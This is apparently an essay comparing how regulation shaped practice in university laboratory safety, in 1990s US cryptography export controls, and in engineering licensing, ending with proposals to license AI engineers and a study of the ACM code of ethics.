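*Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey 2014) combines three research projects to examine how people at different ranks see regulators. In the first, Gray spent five months as a production worker in a Canadian steel and car-parts factory. The second drew on interviews with 158 truck drivers at American truck stops. The third covered university laboratories, with 281 interviewees at 55 universities and six years of fieldwork at one large university. Researchers there regarded the university's own safety staff, as well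 as government inspectors, as regulators.

Professors tended to see a regulator as an obstacle, someone who didn't understand the work and slowed it down. Technicians and undergraduates saw a threat to their jobs. Safety officers, who dealt with inspectors often, saw an ally. Graduate students held all three views. The Regulatory Review's *How Do Industry Insiders View Regulations?* (2012), a report of a talk by Silbey, attributes the differences to how much contact people have with officials. Contact can't be the whole explanation, because professors and technicians both had little of it and still reacted differently. Gray and Silbey also point to expertise and to how freely people can run their own work, which professors can do far more than technicians.

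The factory showed that fear of regulators can produce symbolic compliance, carried out by people who had no say in the policy. Gray arrived one day to find the floor clean, the guards back on the machines and the workers in protective equipment. Visitors were touring the factory that day, and by the next day the oil spills were back and the guards were off again. One worker had filled in forms saying he had received safety training when he hadn't. He told Gray that he didn't want to be responsible for 450 people losing their jobs.

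Gray and Silbey only hypothesize a link between these attitudes and compliance. If they are right, laboratories have a particular problem, because professors have the most power to change how a laboratory works but are the least impressed by regulators. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, add that outsiders find scientific work hard to follow, and that university policy is only loosely connected to what people do in the laboratory.

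### An inspection at Eastern University

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) gives the most detailed account of a university trying to change this. From 2001 to 2007, a team of ethnographers observed a large American research university with more than 500 laboratories, which they call Eastern. For about fifty years, separate groups of specialists in areas such as radiation, biological hazards and chemicals had run safety there largely as they saw fit.

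In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern, a university, for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Eastern had no spills, leaks or toxic emissions on record, and both sides regarded all but one of the violations as minor. The inspectors were troubled that nobody could tell them who was responsible for what. Even when a laboratory was in excellent order, its staff might be unable to show how it had got that way. To avoid a fine and public embarrassment, Eastern signed a consent decree, a legally binding settlement, in which it promised to build a safety management system within five years.

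The inspection was part of an EPA initiative on universities and did not follow an accident at Eastern, so it is easier than usual to attribute what happened next to the law.

The new system made scientists and their departments responsible for compliance. Departments hired coordinators, sometimes sharing one, to inspect laboratories and get problems fixed. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but no deep training in the hazards. The biology department's coordinator, for instance, had been a technician at a research hospital. The specialists treated the coordinators as interlopers and avoided helping them, and department heads took little notice of them unless something went wrong. One coordinator said the worst thing was to walk into a laboratory and admit to not knowing what people needed to do.

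But the coordinators often didn't know the answer, because the rules didn't cover the question. When a researcher asked what could go down the sink, they spent weeks asking specialists, scientists, the university's maintenance department and somebody's spouse, and got conflicting answers. A training course had taught them that even coffee was technically too acidic to pour down the sink, yet laboratories were pouring out bleach.

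They then discovered that many scientists believed a treatment system in the basement purified whatever they poured down the drain. One old building once had such a system. Some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but forty years of renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Older scientists had taught the habit to younger ones, and laboratories had kept it when they moved to buildings with no treatment system.

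The coordinators settled on one list of eleven kinds of substance that could go down any drain, and the university put it on stickers above the sinks. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory, and that such a cautious list would mean more waste to haul away. The coordinators accepted the extra waste in exchange for a rule that people could follow. When the EPA came back in the seventh year, it found that Eastern still sometimes broke some regulations, but it was satisfied that the university now had a way to detect violations and respond to them, and it lifted the decree.

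The people who wrote this standard had checked the pipes themselves, which may reassure readers of Edelman who are uneasy about a regulator accepting an organisation's own view of what is adequate.

Huising and Silbey think the coordinators could do this only because outside inspectors were certain to return, their time was mostly unscheduled, and their managers left them alone. The arrangement was also fragile, because senior administrators praised individual coordinators as technically strong or personable and did not see that the coordinators had worked most of it out together.

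### Two safety offices in the same laboratories

The coordinators had to earn cooperation because they lacked expertise. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, found that experts at Eastern had to earn it too. Huising compared two of the specialist groups, the biosafety officers and the health physicists, who handle radiation safety. Both groups had a legal mandate, oversaw the same 71 laboratories, reviewed research plans, trained researchers and helped laboratories get the internal licence required to use biological or radioactive materials. Their qualifications were also similar, usually a master's degree. Huising shadowed them five days a week for four months, returned for several days a month over the next 22 months, and conducted 61 formal interviews.

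The biosafety officers left the menial part of the job to contractors, maintenance staff and the laboratories, and concentrated on the science and the regulations. The health physicists did the menial work themselves, collecting waste, delivering supplies, checking benches with Geiger counters and taking wipe samples from floors and sinks.

| | Biosafety officers | Health physicists |
|---|---|---|
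| Office founded | 1977 | 1949 |
| Usual presence in a laboratory | Once a year, by arrangement | Two or three times a month, unannounced |
| Waste and supplies | Left to others | Handled themselves |
| Main contacts | Professors | Everyone in the laboratory |
| Researchers' complaints in the study | 13 | 7 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 11 | 0 |

Huising distinguishes formal authority, the right to give instructions, from relational authority, the ability to get people to follow them voluntarily. Law and the university had given both groups formal authority, but only the health physicists had much relational authority.

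Health physicists and biosafety officers both required laboratory doors to stay closed, and researchers hated the rule. When a health physicist found a door open and the whole room complained, he listened, agreed that the rule was a nuisance, said it still applied, and over the next two days kept putting his head round the door to wave. The biosafety officers reprimanded laboratories for open doors at the annual inspection and left. They didn't know how angry people were until the complaints reached the managers, who asked which regulation required closed doors. No regulation did; the biosafety officers had made the rule on their own professional judgement. The university abolished it for biological work and replaced the signs.

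Something similar happened with used needles and broken glass. A health physicist who found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin told the laboratory to fix its mistake, left the right container and arranged new training within a week, and no manager ever heard about it. Biosafety officers were responsible for biological sharps, and laboratories that mishandled these got a formal warning after the yearly inspection. Many researchers were confused about the rules and complained. Managers eventually gave the job to the health physicists, who asked for more staff and money in return and got them.

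Through frequent visits, the health physicists learned which laboratories were under pressure to publish, and so more likely to make mistakes. They also learned which researchers needed a threat and which only needed teasing. The visits gave them chances to correct people privately, so nobody lost face, and to do favours. The most senior of them once climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters because an outside contractor would have taken days. Researchers who owed them something were more willing to put up with their rules.

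None of this made the health physicists prestigious. Researchers called them a nuisance and worse, and one professor introduced a health physicist to the laboratory as "here to tell you about some bullshit". The health physicists knew their standing was low, whereas the biosafety officers wanted to be the scientists' peers. One biosafety officer was nearly hit by a car while dashing across a street to greet a famous professor. The biosafety officers at Eastern handed their dirty work to others and lost part of their jurisdiction, although sociologists of the professions, including Abbott, had generally thought that doing so protects an occupation's standing.

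The comparison is unusually well matched, but it covers only two offices at one university. Radiation is easy to detect with a meter, while rules about biological waste are more varied and may be harder to explain. Huising treats the two legal mandates as equivalent, but the committee that approved radiation work was also registered with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so researchers may have seen more force behind the radiation rules. Complaints mattered only because Eastern had just hired managers who wanted to take over the specialists' work and welcomed a reason to do so. In the decades before, the two groups' different habits had made no difference to recorded accidents.

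Huising expects expertise alone to be enough when staff deal with people who rank below them. The finding should therefore apply best in places where researchers outrank the staff who check them, which may include AI companies.

### Rules that scientists adopted as their own

Safety staff are absent most of the time, so safety depends largely on what scientists do among themselves. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) is based on 17 months that Evans spent in a university laboratory that studied cancer and blood diseases. The laboratory had 41 members and worked with radioactive materials, toxic chemicals and a virus that could infect humans. Evans watched people work about two and a half days a week and conducted 33 interviews.

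The researchers identified 33 recurring safety practices and asked which dangers the scientists thought each one guarded against. Regulations dealt mainly with harm to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists also worried about contaminating their experiments and about losing trust in one another. They associated 15 of the practices with all four dangers, and they followed those practices consistently and expected others to do the same. Some of these 15 were legal requirements, and others were rules the laboratory had made itself.

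One legal requirement was that everyone sign a logbook after using radioactive material. A researcher found a radioactive spill in an oven that colleagues borrowed, but nobody had signed. He emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise it at the next meeting. Some colleagues started wearing radiation badges that they normally left off. The culprit eventually confessed and had to repeat the training. The laboratory's senior scientist lectured him, saying that the amount of radiation was small, and was more upset by the carelessness. The logbook was meant to help the authorities track radioactive material, but the scientists were using it to monitor one another.

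The rules required laboratory coats for most tasks, but experienced scientists put one on only for work they considered dangerous, so others nearby took a coat as a sign to keep clear. Wearing one all the time marked someone as a novice. People teased newcomers with the line "Laboratory coats are for when you are cold", and one new doctoral student called herself and two colleagues the laboratory coat gang. The senior scientist nevertheless made beginners wear coats around the more hazardous materials, because they didn't yet know enough to protect themselves in other ways. This fits Nadler's point that people take in a law through their group, since everyone knew the rule but respected those who knew when to ignore it.

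People in the lab followed a few rules only for show. Fire regulations required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling. Before the yearly inspection, the senior scientist went round with a marked ruler and had people take down whatever was too high. Afterwards, they gradually put it back.

Evans and Silbey conclude that the scientists had come to use regulation to control their own work. They followed rules without exception when the rules also protected what they cared about, and otherwise used their judgement. This conclusion may be partly circular, since the researchers learned what scientists thought was at stake largely by watching and listening to the same people whose compliance they were explaining. But penalties alone don't easily explain the logbook and the coats, because the scientists insisted on one and mocked the other even though inspectors were rarely there to see either.

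### Whether the rules make anyone safer

Many researchers think safety rules take up their time without preventing accidents, and they have some evidence. Eastern had a clean environmental record before the EPA found 3,000 violations there. One researcher there estimated that the door rule meant getting up about 40 times a day, and argued that opening doors with chemicals in hand made a spill more likely. In the laboratory that Evans studied, people were supposed to wear gloves when carrying cells but not while riding in the lift, which they had to take to reach one of the machines.

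The history of recombinant DNA also offers the critics some support. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as the accidents people had feared did not happen. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole alarm had been a mistake.

Defenders of the rules can reply that a clean record depends on what people report. Members of the laboratory in Evans and Silbey's study often cleaned up spills without calling the safety office, because a visit could stop everyone's work and make the person responsible look incompetent. A stronger reply is that scientists at Eastern had been pouring chemical waste into sinks, believing that somebody was treating it. The mistake was discovered only because the consent decree had created jobs for people with time to investigate.

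The law is also not always the source of the burden. The biosafety officers came up with the closed-door rule themselves, and the university dropped it once it learned that no regulation required it. Regulation did not drive biologists out of Cambridge either, and the city became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology with its ordinance in force.

The ethnographies can't settle the argument because they did not measure injuries or releases before and after a rule took effect. They make a good case that rules can uncover dangerous habits, but a much weaker one that closed doors or clear shelves prevented any harm.

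### The four questions

Some practices did become expected without enforcement. Scientists signed the radiation logbook, announced when they were working with the virus, and thought badly of colleagues who didn't. In recombinant DNA research, the scientists' own pause came before the guidelines, so the law was less responsible for the basic caution in that field. A clear and familiar rule can also fail to become a norm, even among people who take safety seriously, as the rule on laboratory coats did.

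Because laboratories needed a licence to use biological or radioactive materials, committees and safety offices were given formal power to approve work. In practice, the safety staff's influence depended on their relations with researchers, and the biosafety officers at Eastern lost control of several tasks although the law had not changed. In the most obvious case of someone stopping work, a city inspector, rather than Eastern's own staff, emptied one of its buildings until the corridors were clear enough.

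The law changed hiring more than prestige. It created the coordinators' jobs, and the health physicists gained staff and money when they took over responsibility for needles and broken glass. But Huising remarks that a researcher would probably have been surprised to learn that the person lying under the bench to check a sink trap had a doctorate in nuclear medicine. Being careful did help a scientist's reputation among other scientists. They took sloppiness with hazards as a sign of sloppy science and admired colleagues who could judge a danger for themselves.

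The work itself changed in some places, but elsewhere only its appearance did. Eastern replaced inconsistent habits for handling waste with a single rule that its own staff had checked against the plumbing. In the laboratory with the marked ruler, the shelves complied with the fire code only about once a year.

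## Cryptographers and the export controls of the 1990s

Laboratory scientists grumbled about safety rules and ignored a few, but many American cryptographers in the 1990s thought the government's encryption rules were illegitimate and admired the people who fought them.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law treated it as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers. Americans could use any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to send it abroad, and posting a free program on the Internet counted as export. Anyone who exported it without a licence risked up to 51 months in prison, the journalist Charles Arthur reported in the *Independent*. The rules were meant to protect the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the computer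 scientist Matt Blaze (2011) recalled that officials made clear to companies that they would never license a product whose encryption they couldn't break. Companies therefore had good reason to leave strong encryption out of their products.

### An older quarrel about publishing

The disputes of the 1970s suggest that the cryptographers were at least partly defending a norm they already had.

In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met communicate securely. In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter warning that papers on encryption might violate arms export law. The IEEE had published Hellman's work, and he and his students were due to present more that autumn at its conference on information theory. Reporters found that Joseph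 Meyer, who wrote the letter, worked for the NSA, though the agency's director said Meyer had acted alone.

Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could publish legally, but warned that if a court disagreed, the university could neither pay his fine nor go to jail in his place. Two of Hellman's students wanted to present their papers anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. In October 1977 they stood on the stage in silence while Hellman presented for them. The government did not prosecute anyone.

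In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests.

Researchers were therefore taking legal risks to publish more than a decade before the fights of the 1990s, but they were also willing to compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, which proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The arrangement lasted about ten years.

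Cryptographers thus had an established norm of open publication, but not of open hostility to the government. The export controls and the plans that came with them probably did much to create that hostility. The field had also changed. In 1982 it consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. By the 1990s it had attracted many programmers and companies with no reason to defer to the NSA.

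### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the government offered to let companies export strong encryption freely if they used the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed so that investigators could decrypt communications.

Under this arrangement, called key escrow, each Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies would each hold part of it. At the start of a telephone call, the chip sent a copy of the key for that call, locked with the chip's permanent key. Police with authority to tap the line could get the two parts from the agencies, combine them, and unlock the call. Everyone else would still face strong encryption. AT&T had announced a telephone scrambler without such access. It recalled that device and sold a Clipper version instead, and the government agreed to buy many of them.

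Most of the objections to Clipper were practical. Criminals were unlikely to choose a system that the government could decrypt. The store of keys would be a tempting target for thieves. Clipper also required a special chip just as ordinary software was making encryption almost free. The NSA had kept the cipher secret, so outsiders could not check it.

To answer the last complaint, the government invited independent experts to examine the cipher. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says She Can't Crack the Clipper Chip*, six declined and five agreed, including Dorothy Denning, head of computer science at Georgetown University. The newspaper thought she was staking her reputation on the result.

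Denning's defense of escrow hurt her reputation in some circles, including among the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists who hoped to protect individual freedom with encryption. andrew (1996) wrote on their mailing list that Denning was learned enough to deserve respect whatever her politics, but had forfeited it by vouching for a cipher after a few days' study. The complaint was about professional standards as well as politics. When another member called Denning the only noted cryptographer he knew of who defended escrow so strongly, Ellison (1996) replied that he had met some others, most notably Silvio Micali, but that Micali had a financial interest in it.

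A mailing list of activists is weak evidence of what cryptographers in general thought. Defending escrow did not ruin the career of everyone who did it, since Micali went on to share the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

### Blaze, Zimmermann and Bernstein

Blaze was a young researcher at Bell Labs, part of AT&T, the only company to make a full Clipper product. The NSA gave him a related device to experiment with and agreed to let him publish his findings. In 1994 he showed that a user could make the device accept a false access field, keeping its strong encryption while shutting investigators out. Some AT&T executives couldn't see why an employee would publish this. Bell Labs' managers defended him, arguing that a scientist's job was to tell the truth.

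The *New York Times* ran the story at the top of its front page. Metzger (1994), a friend of Blaze's, called the finding "a slick piece of work" but wasn't sure how practical it was. The government standards agency NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* argued that the method was too slow for telephone calls, and that anyone who wanted to avoid the police would simply use a different device. Both criticisms were fair, but the second conceded one of the main objections to Clipper. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without his paper, because of the cost and danger of storing so many keys.

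Programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in June 1991 because he feared that Congress was about to restrict encryption. The program soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put it on the Internet. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving reasons and warned the public not to infer any change of policy.

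By then he was already winning awards. The biography on his website, *Philip Zimmermann*, lists one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, in 1995 and one from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in 1996. He later sold his company, became a professor at Delft University of Technology, and entered the Internet Hall of Fame "for bringing cryptology to the masses". This is good evidence of prestige, but much of that prestige came from campaigners, the trade press and the wider Internet industry, so it is weaker evidence of what research cryptographers thought of him.

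Daniel Bernstein sued the government over the export rules. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that they controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool that turns data into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. He thought the distinction absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle that turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system. Its source code (the version of a program that people write and read) filled less than four pages. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish either the code or the academic paper that described it. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper.

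In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that officials were therefore licensing speech, with almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court review. The dissenting judge replied that most people who download encryption code want to use it and have no interest in reading it. Bernstein, by then a professor in Chicago, had the support of some of the most respected people in his field, including Diffie and Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the widely used RSA system. Both had joined a brief in the case with civil-liberties groups and the policy committee of the main American computing society.

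None of the three openly broke the law. Blaze had the NSA's permission, Zimmermann denied exporting anything, and Bernstein asked the government what he was allowed to publish and then sued over the answer.

### The rules relax

The appeals court soon withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the regulations before that could happen, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein got most of what he wanted in practice, but the case set no lasting precedent.

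The new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute them to a long struggle between the government and the computer industry. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, and in an introduction to the paper they described the result of seven years' work as a better environment for Sun's development and marketing. Principle and commercial interest both favoured looser controls, so it is hard to say how much the cryptographers' protests achieved by themselves.

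The worst fears of the police did not come true in the following decade. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 wiretaps in one year. Investigators encountered encryption six times, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The resisters probably owe some of their later reputation to having been right.

Their opposition also continued after the controls ended. In 2015, when officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages, fifteen experts, including Blaze, Diffie, Landau and Rivest, published *Keys Under Doormats*, which argued that such access would make everyone less secure.

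### Less political than the legend

*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) argues that most academic cryptographers took little part in politics. Founders such as Diffie and Hellman cared about it, but as the field grew, academics came to treat cryptography as a set of mathematical puzzles and mostly left the advocacy to the cypherpunks. An NSA employee who attended Eurocrypt, a leading research conference, in 1992 was delighted to find so little of practical use there, and wrote that things could hardly "have been better for our purposes".

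Rogaway supported the argument by comparing two influential papers from the early 1980s. David Chaum had proposed a way to hide who was sending email to whom, and Shafi Goldwasser and Micali had given a rigorous mathematical definition of secure encryption. The two papers had similar numbers of citations, but Rogaway found that the ten most-cited papers building on each had appeared in entirely different places. Those that built on Goldwasser and Micali's work appeared mostly at the core conferences on cryptography and theory, while those that built on Chaum's appeared elsewhere and discussed social problems much more.

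Twenty papers are a small sample, and conference reviewers may find good mathematics easier to judge than good politics. Still, the comparison suggests that academic cryptography gave its usual rewards to theorists while the public celebrated Zimmermann. But Rogaway made this argument in a distinguished lecture at the invitation of the cryptographers' research association, so the field was at least somewhat open to criticism.

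### When defiance earns respect

Even apolitical researchers had reason to sympathise with Bernstein, because the rules affected the core of their work. Cryptographers publish their ideas, often as code, so that others can test them by trying to break them. The voluntary review of the 1980s, which involved only an early look at papers, met far less resistance.

Experts also thought the controls were futile. The regulations allowed people to export encryption code printed in a book but not the same code on a floppy disk. Someone who defied such a rule could look like a better engineer than the official who wrote it. Because the First Amendment protects speech, resisters had a realistic chance of winning in court, so they could fight the government without becoming criminals. Institutional support also helped. Stanford promised to defend Hellman, Bell Labs stood by Blaze, and newspapers generally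 took the researchers' side.

Admiration can also tempt people to defy a rule for the wrong reasons. Hellman later told Stanford Magazine that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and followed his ego, believing he would never have more of an impact on society. The memory troubled him, though he still thought he would have done most of the same things.

Few AI rules meet these conditions. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities doesn't stop researchers from publishing, and many experts think such tests are useful. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, so companies that declined to sign it weren't taking the kind of risk Hellman took. A law that required a licence to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would come much closer. Developers of open models would see it as an attack on their work, and could argue that foreign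 models would be available anyway. But AI researchers disagree about how dangerous such models are, so many might condemn someone who defied the law, even if many others admired them.

### The four questions

The export controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from foreigners, but doing so never became a norm among cryptographers. Fear did make some people cautious. Fletcher cited a law professor who had censored his own work, and companies that avoided criticising the officials who decided on their licences. The norm cryptographers upheld without enforcement was open publication, which predated the fights of the 1990s. The controls seem to have left them with a lasting suspicion of government access.

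Licensing officials, advised by the NSA, gained the power to stop exports. They used it effectively against products but had much less success against papers. The NSA also had influence outside the export rules. In the 1970s, it had pressed IBM to shorten the keys in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, which would have made them easier to guess, and the two settled on 56. No group of cryptographers gained a right to approve their colleagues' work.

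Prestige shifted towards the resisters, at least in public. Zimmermann won awards, and Denning lost the respect of some activists. The effect was weaker inside universities, where a researcher could do very well by ignoring the dispute or even by supporting escrow.

The controls greatly changed the work but not the beliefs of the people doing it. Companies left strong encryption out of products that needed it, and AT&T withdrew a product it had already announced. Blaze regrets that the fight over the controls preoccupied cryptographers while engineers were designing the basic technology of the web, whose users have had to put up with the weak security ever since.

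## Licensing engineers, from civil engineering to proposals for AI

Occupational licensing restricts who may do a job, whereas the export controls required a licence to ship a product abroad but let anyone work as a cryptographer. Some lawyers and engineers want to license the people who build AI.

In most American states, only a licensed professional engineer may sell engineering services to the public or approve road or building plans that need a state agency's acceptance. Candidates usually need an accredited degree, four years' experience and recommendations from licensed engineers, and they usually have to pass two exams. Hundreds of people may work on a design, but only the person who approves it needs a licence.

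A licensed engineer puts a seal on the plans and takes responsibility for them. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma recounts in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each engineer answered only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design answers for all of it.

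Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers over the collapse. Revoking a licence goes further than dismissal by an employer, because it stops a careless engineer from doing the same work for anyone else in the state.

### Texas after the school explosion

In 1907, Wyoming passed the first American law to license engineers. By 1937, according to the ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, 40 states licensed some or all of their engineers.

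Texas did not yet license engineers when a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, on 18 March 1937, killing nearly 300 students and teachers. Many people thought poor engineering was partly to blame, according to SNAC's archival record *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*. Ten weeks later Texas had a law reserving both the practice of engineering and the title "engineer" for people with a licence. The agency that enforces it, now the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, still traces its origin to the explosion.

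But Texas engineers had wanted such a law before the explosion. They formed a state society, TSPE, in 1936 and campaigned for a licensing bill in the same legislative session. The disaster probably explains the law's timing better than its content, which the engineers could have copied from any of 40 other states. Texas also began to require gas companies to add a smell to natural gas so that people would notice leaks, which probably did more to prevent a similar explosion than licensing engineers did.

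Even in the older fields, many engineers never get a licence. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that about 40% of civil engineers but only 10% of electrical engineers were licensed in 2001. Civil engineers often need a licence because they work for the public or sign documents that a state requires, such as the plans for a county bridge. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company on its own products, such as washing machines.

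### Software engineers who didn't want a licence

In June 1998 the Texas board became the first in the country to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), by the board's former executive director, explains that so many programmers already called themselves software engineers that the legal restrictions on the title could have become a hardship, and the board wanted to give them an easier route to a licence. When a panel from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, asked the board for its reason, the board cited public safety.

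As there was no suitable exam, applicants for a licence needed at least 16 years' experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree. They also needed nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. Programmers who worked full time for a manufacturer didn't need a licence, but they could not call themselves engineers outside the company. Speed recommended "title abstinence", meaning not using the title "engineer".

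It was also unclear which programmers the law covered. Speed thought that financial software generally fell outside engineering and that calling it engineering could therefore be illegal. But the board had adopted a working definition that gave financial systems as an example, according to a member of its advisory committee writing in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002).

A 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature to suspend the new licences died in committee. By May 2002, Texas had 44 licensed software engineers. Two professors at Rice University in Houston had feared that licensing would damage the teaching of computer science. They reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect" and that no student had asked them about it in four years.

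The ACM had by then come out against licensing. Since 1993 it had worked with the IEEE's Computer Society to make software engineering a profession, and the two had written a code of ethics. In May 1999 the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as premature, and in June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002) gives two main reasons. Candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with most software. The public would also take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and nobody knew enough to promise that.

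The council's explanation, *Not Now, Not Like This*, put the second point more simply: "We do not have building codes for programs." The council also suspected that engineering boards, which depend on fees, saw programmers as a growing market.

Knight and Leveson led an ACM task force on safety-critical software that unanimously rejected licensing within the existing system. They pointed out that almost everyone who wrote such software would be exempt because they worked for a company or the government. They also doubted that a multiple-choice exam, updated about every three years, could test the relevant skills. The examiners had dropped other kinds of question because candidates who failed kept challenging the marking.

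Supporters of licensing thought the ACM was asking for too much certainty. Dennis Frailey replied in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) that a university degree guarantees nothing either, and people still find degrees useful. Frailey hoped licensing would force the field to define itself, and warned that if computer scientists stayed away, people who knew less about software would write the rules.

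Phillip Laplante wrote against licensing software engineers in 2005, but changed his mind after reading a history of American medical licensing. He later chaired the committee that wrote a national licensing exam for software engineers. *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (2014), his paper, reports that twelve people took the exam when it was first offered in April 2013, and six passed. Laplante also wrote that licensing was already mandatory for some software engineers in 40 states. If so, few of them took the exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings and 19 registered for the next one. It stopped offering the exam after April 2019.

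IEEE-USA InSight blamed the general engineering exam, which candidates had to pass first and which many good programmers had no preparation for. This can't be the whole explanation, because British programmers could become chartered engineers without any such exam, and few did. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge explained that employers didn't ask for chartered status because few programmers had it, and programmers didn't seek it because employers didn't ask for it.

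David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, argues in *Software Engineering* (2021) that licensing developers achieves almost nothing unless the law reserves certain products for licensed people. He thinks the lack of such a law is why licensing failed in software. This fits the evidence well. Civil engineers get licences because somebody has to seal the plans, but hardly anyone ever needed a sealed program. The low turnout for the licensing exam shows that programmers did not want a voluntary credential, but it is weak evidence of what a compulsory licence would do.

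### Sharma's plan for AI engineers

Sharma proposes a compulsory licence for AI engineers, arguing that much of the harm AI does comes from bad engineering. Sharma cites the hundreds of tools that developers built in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how their illness would progress. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and almost none were fit for use in hospitals, though some hospitals were already using them.

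The plan has roughly four steps:

1. Universities agree on what an AI engineer should learn, and make courses on safety and ethics compulsory. Few degrees require them now.
2. The government, preferably the federal one, requires a licence to build commercial AI. A board that includes members of the public decides which tasks count as AI engineering. Laboratory research and volunteer open-source work need no licence.
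3. The board and professional associations write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years.
4. Tribunals discipline engineers who break the standards, with penalties from extra training to loss of the licence. People harmed by an AI system can also sue its engineers for malpractice.

American courts have refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers, partly because programming is not a licensed profession. If it became one, judges would compare an engineer's conduct with the customary practice of competent colleagues. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers, since a jury could not infer negligence from a bad result alone. Knight and Leveson had worried instead that insurers and courts would gradually decide what good engineering is.

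Sharma also claims that a licence would let engineers refuse their employers. A hospital can't order a physician to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, Meta could not make its engineers publish the most capable models if the profession decided that doing so was against the public interest. In an earlier version of the argument, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma calls the licence a shield against upper management. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them their own reason not to push engineers to break the rules.

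Licensing could help engineers resist pressure from their employers. At Volkswagen, software engineers objected to their managers about code that cheated emissions tests, but they did not go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars. A licensed engineer in that position could say that signing off on the code would end their career. Parnas expects some employers to dislike licensing for this reason.

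However, the protection a license gives an engineer who refuses an order depends on a clear standard. If the rules name the tests that a model must pass before release, the engineer can point to the one it failed. If they only require "adequate" testing, a manager can look for another licensed engineer who interprets the word more loosely. Sharma supports the claim with analogies to medicine and law. It would be more convincing with evidence of how often licensed engineers in other fields refuse an order and keep their jobs.

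### A code of ethics without penalties

Software developers already have a professional code of ethics, which the ACM adopted in 1972 and updated in 2018. Sharma considers it too thin and too weak. The ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions, but courts and employers don't have to enforce it.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code made any difference. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the rest. All then considered eleven dilemmas, many adapted from questions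 programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

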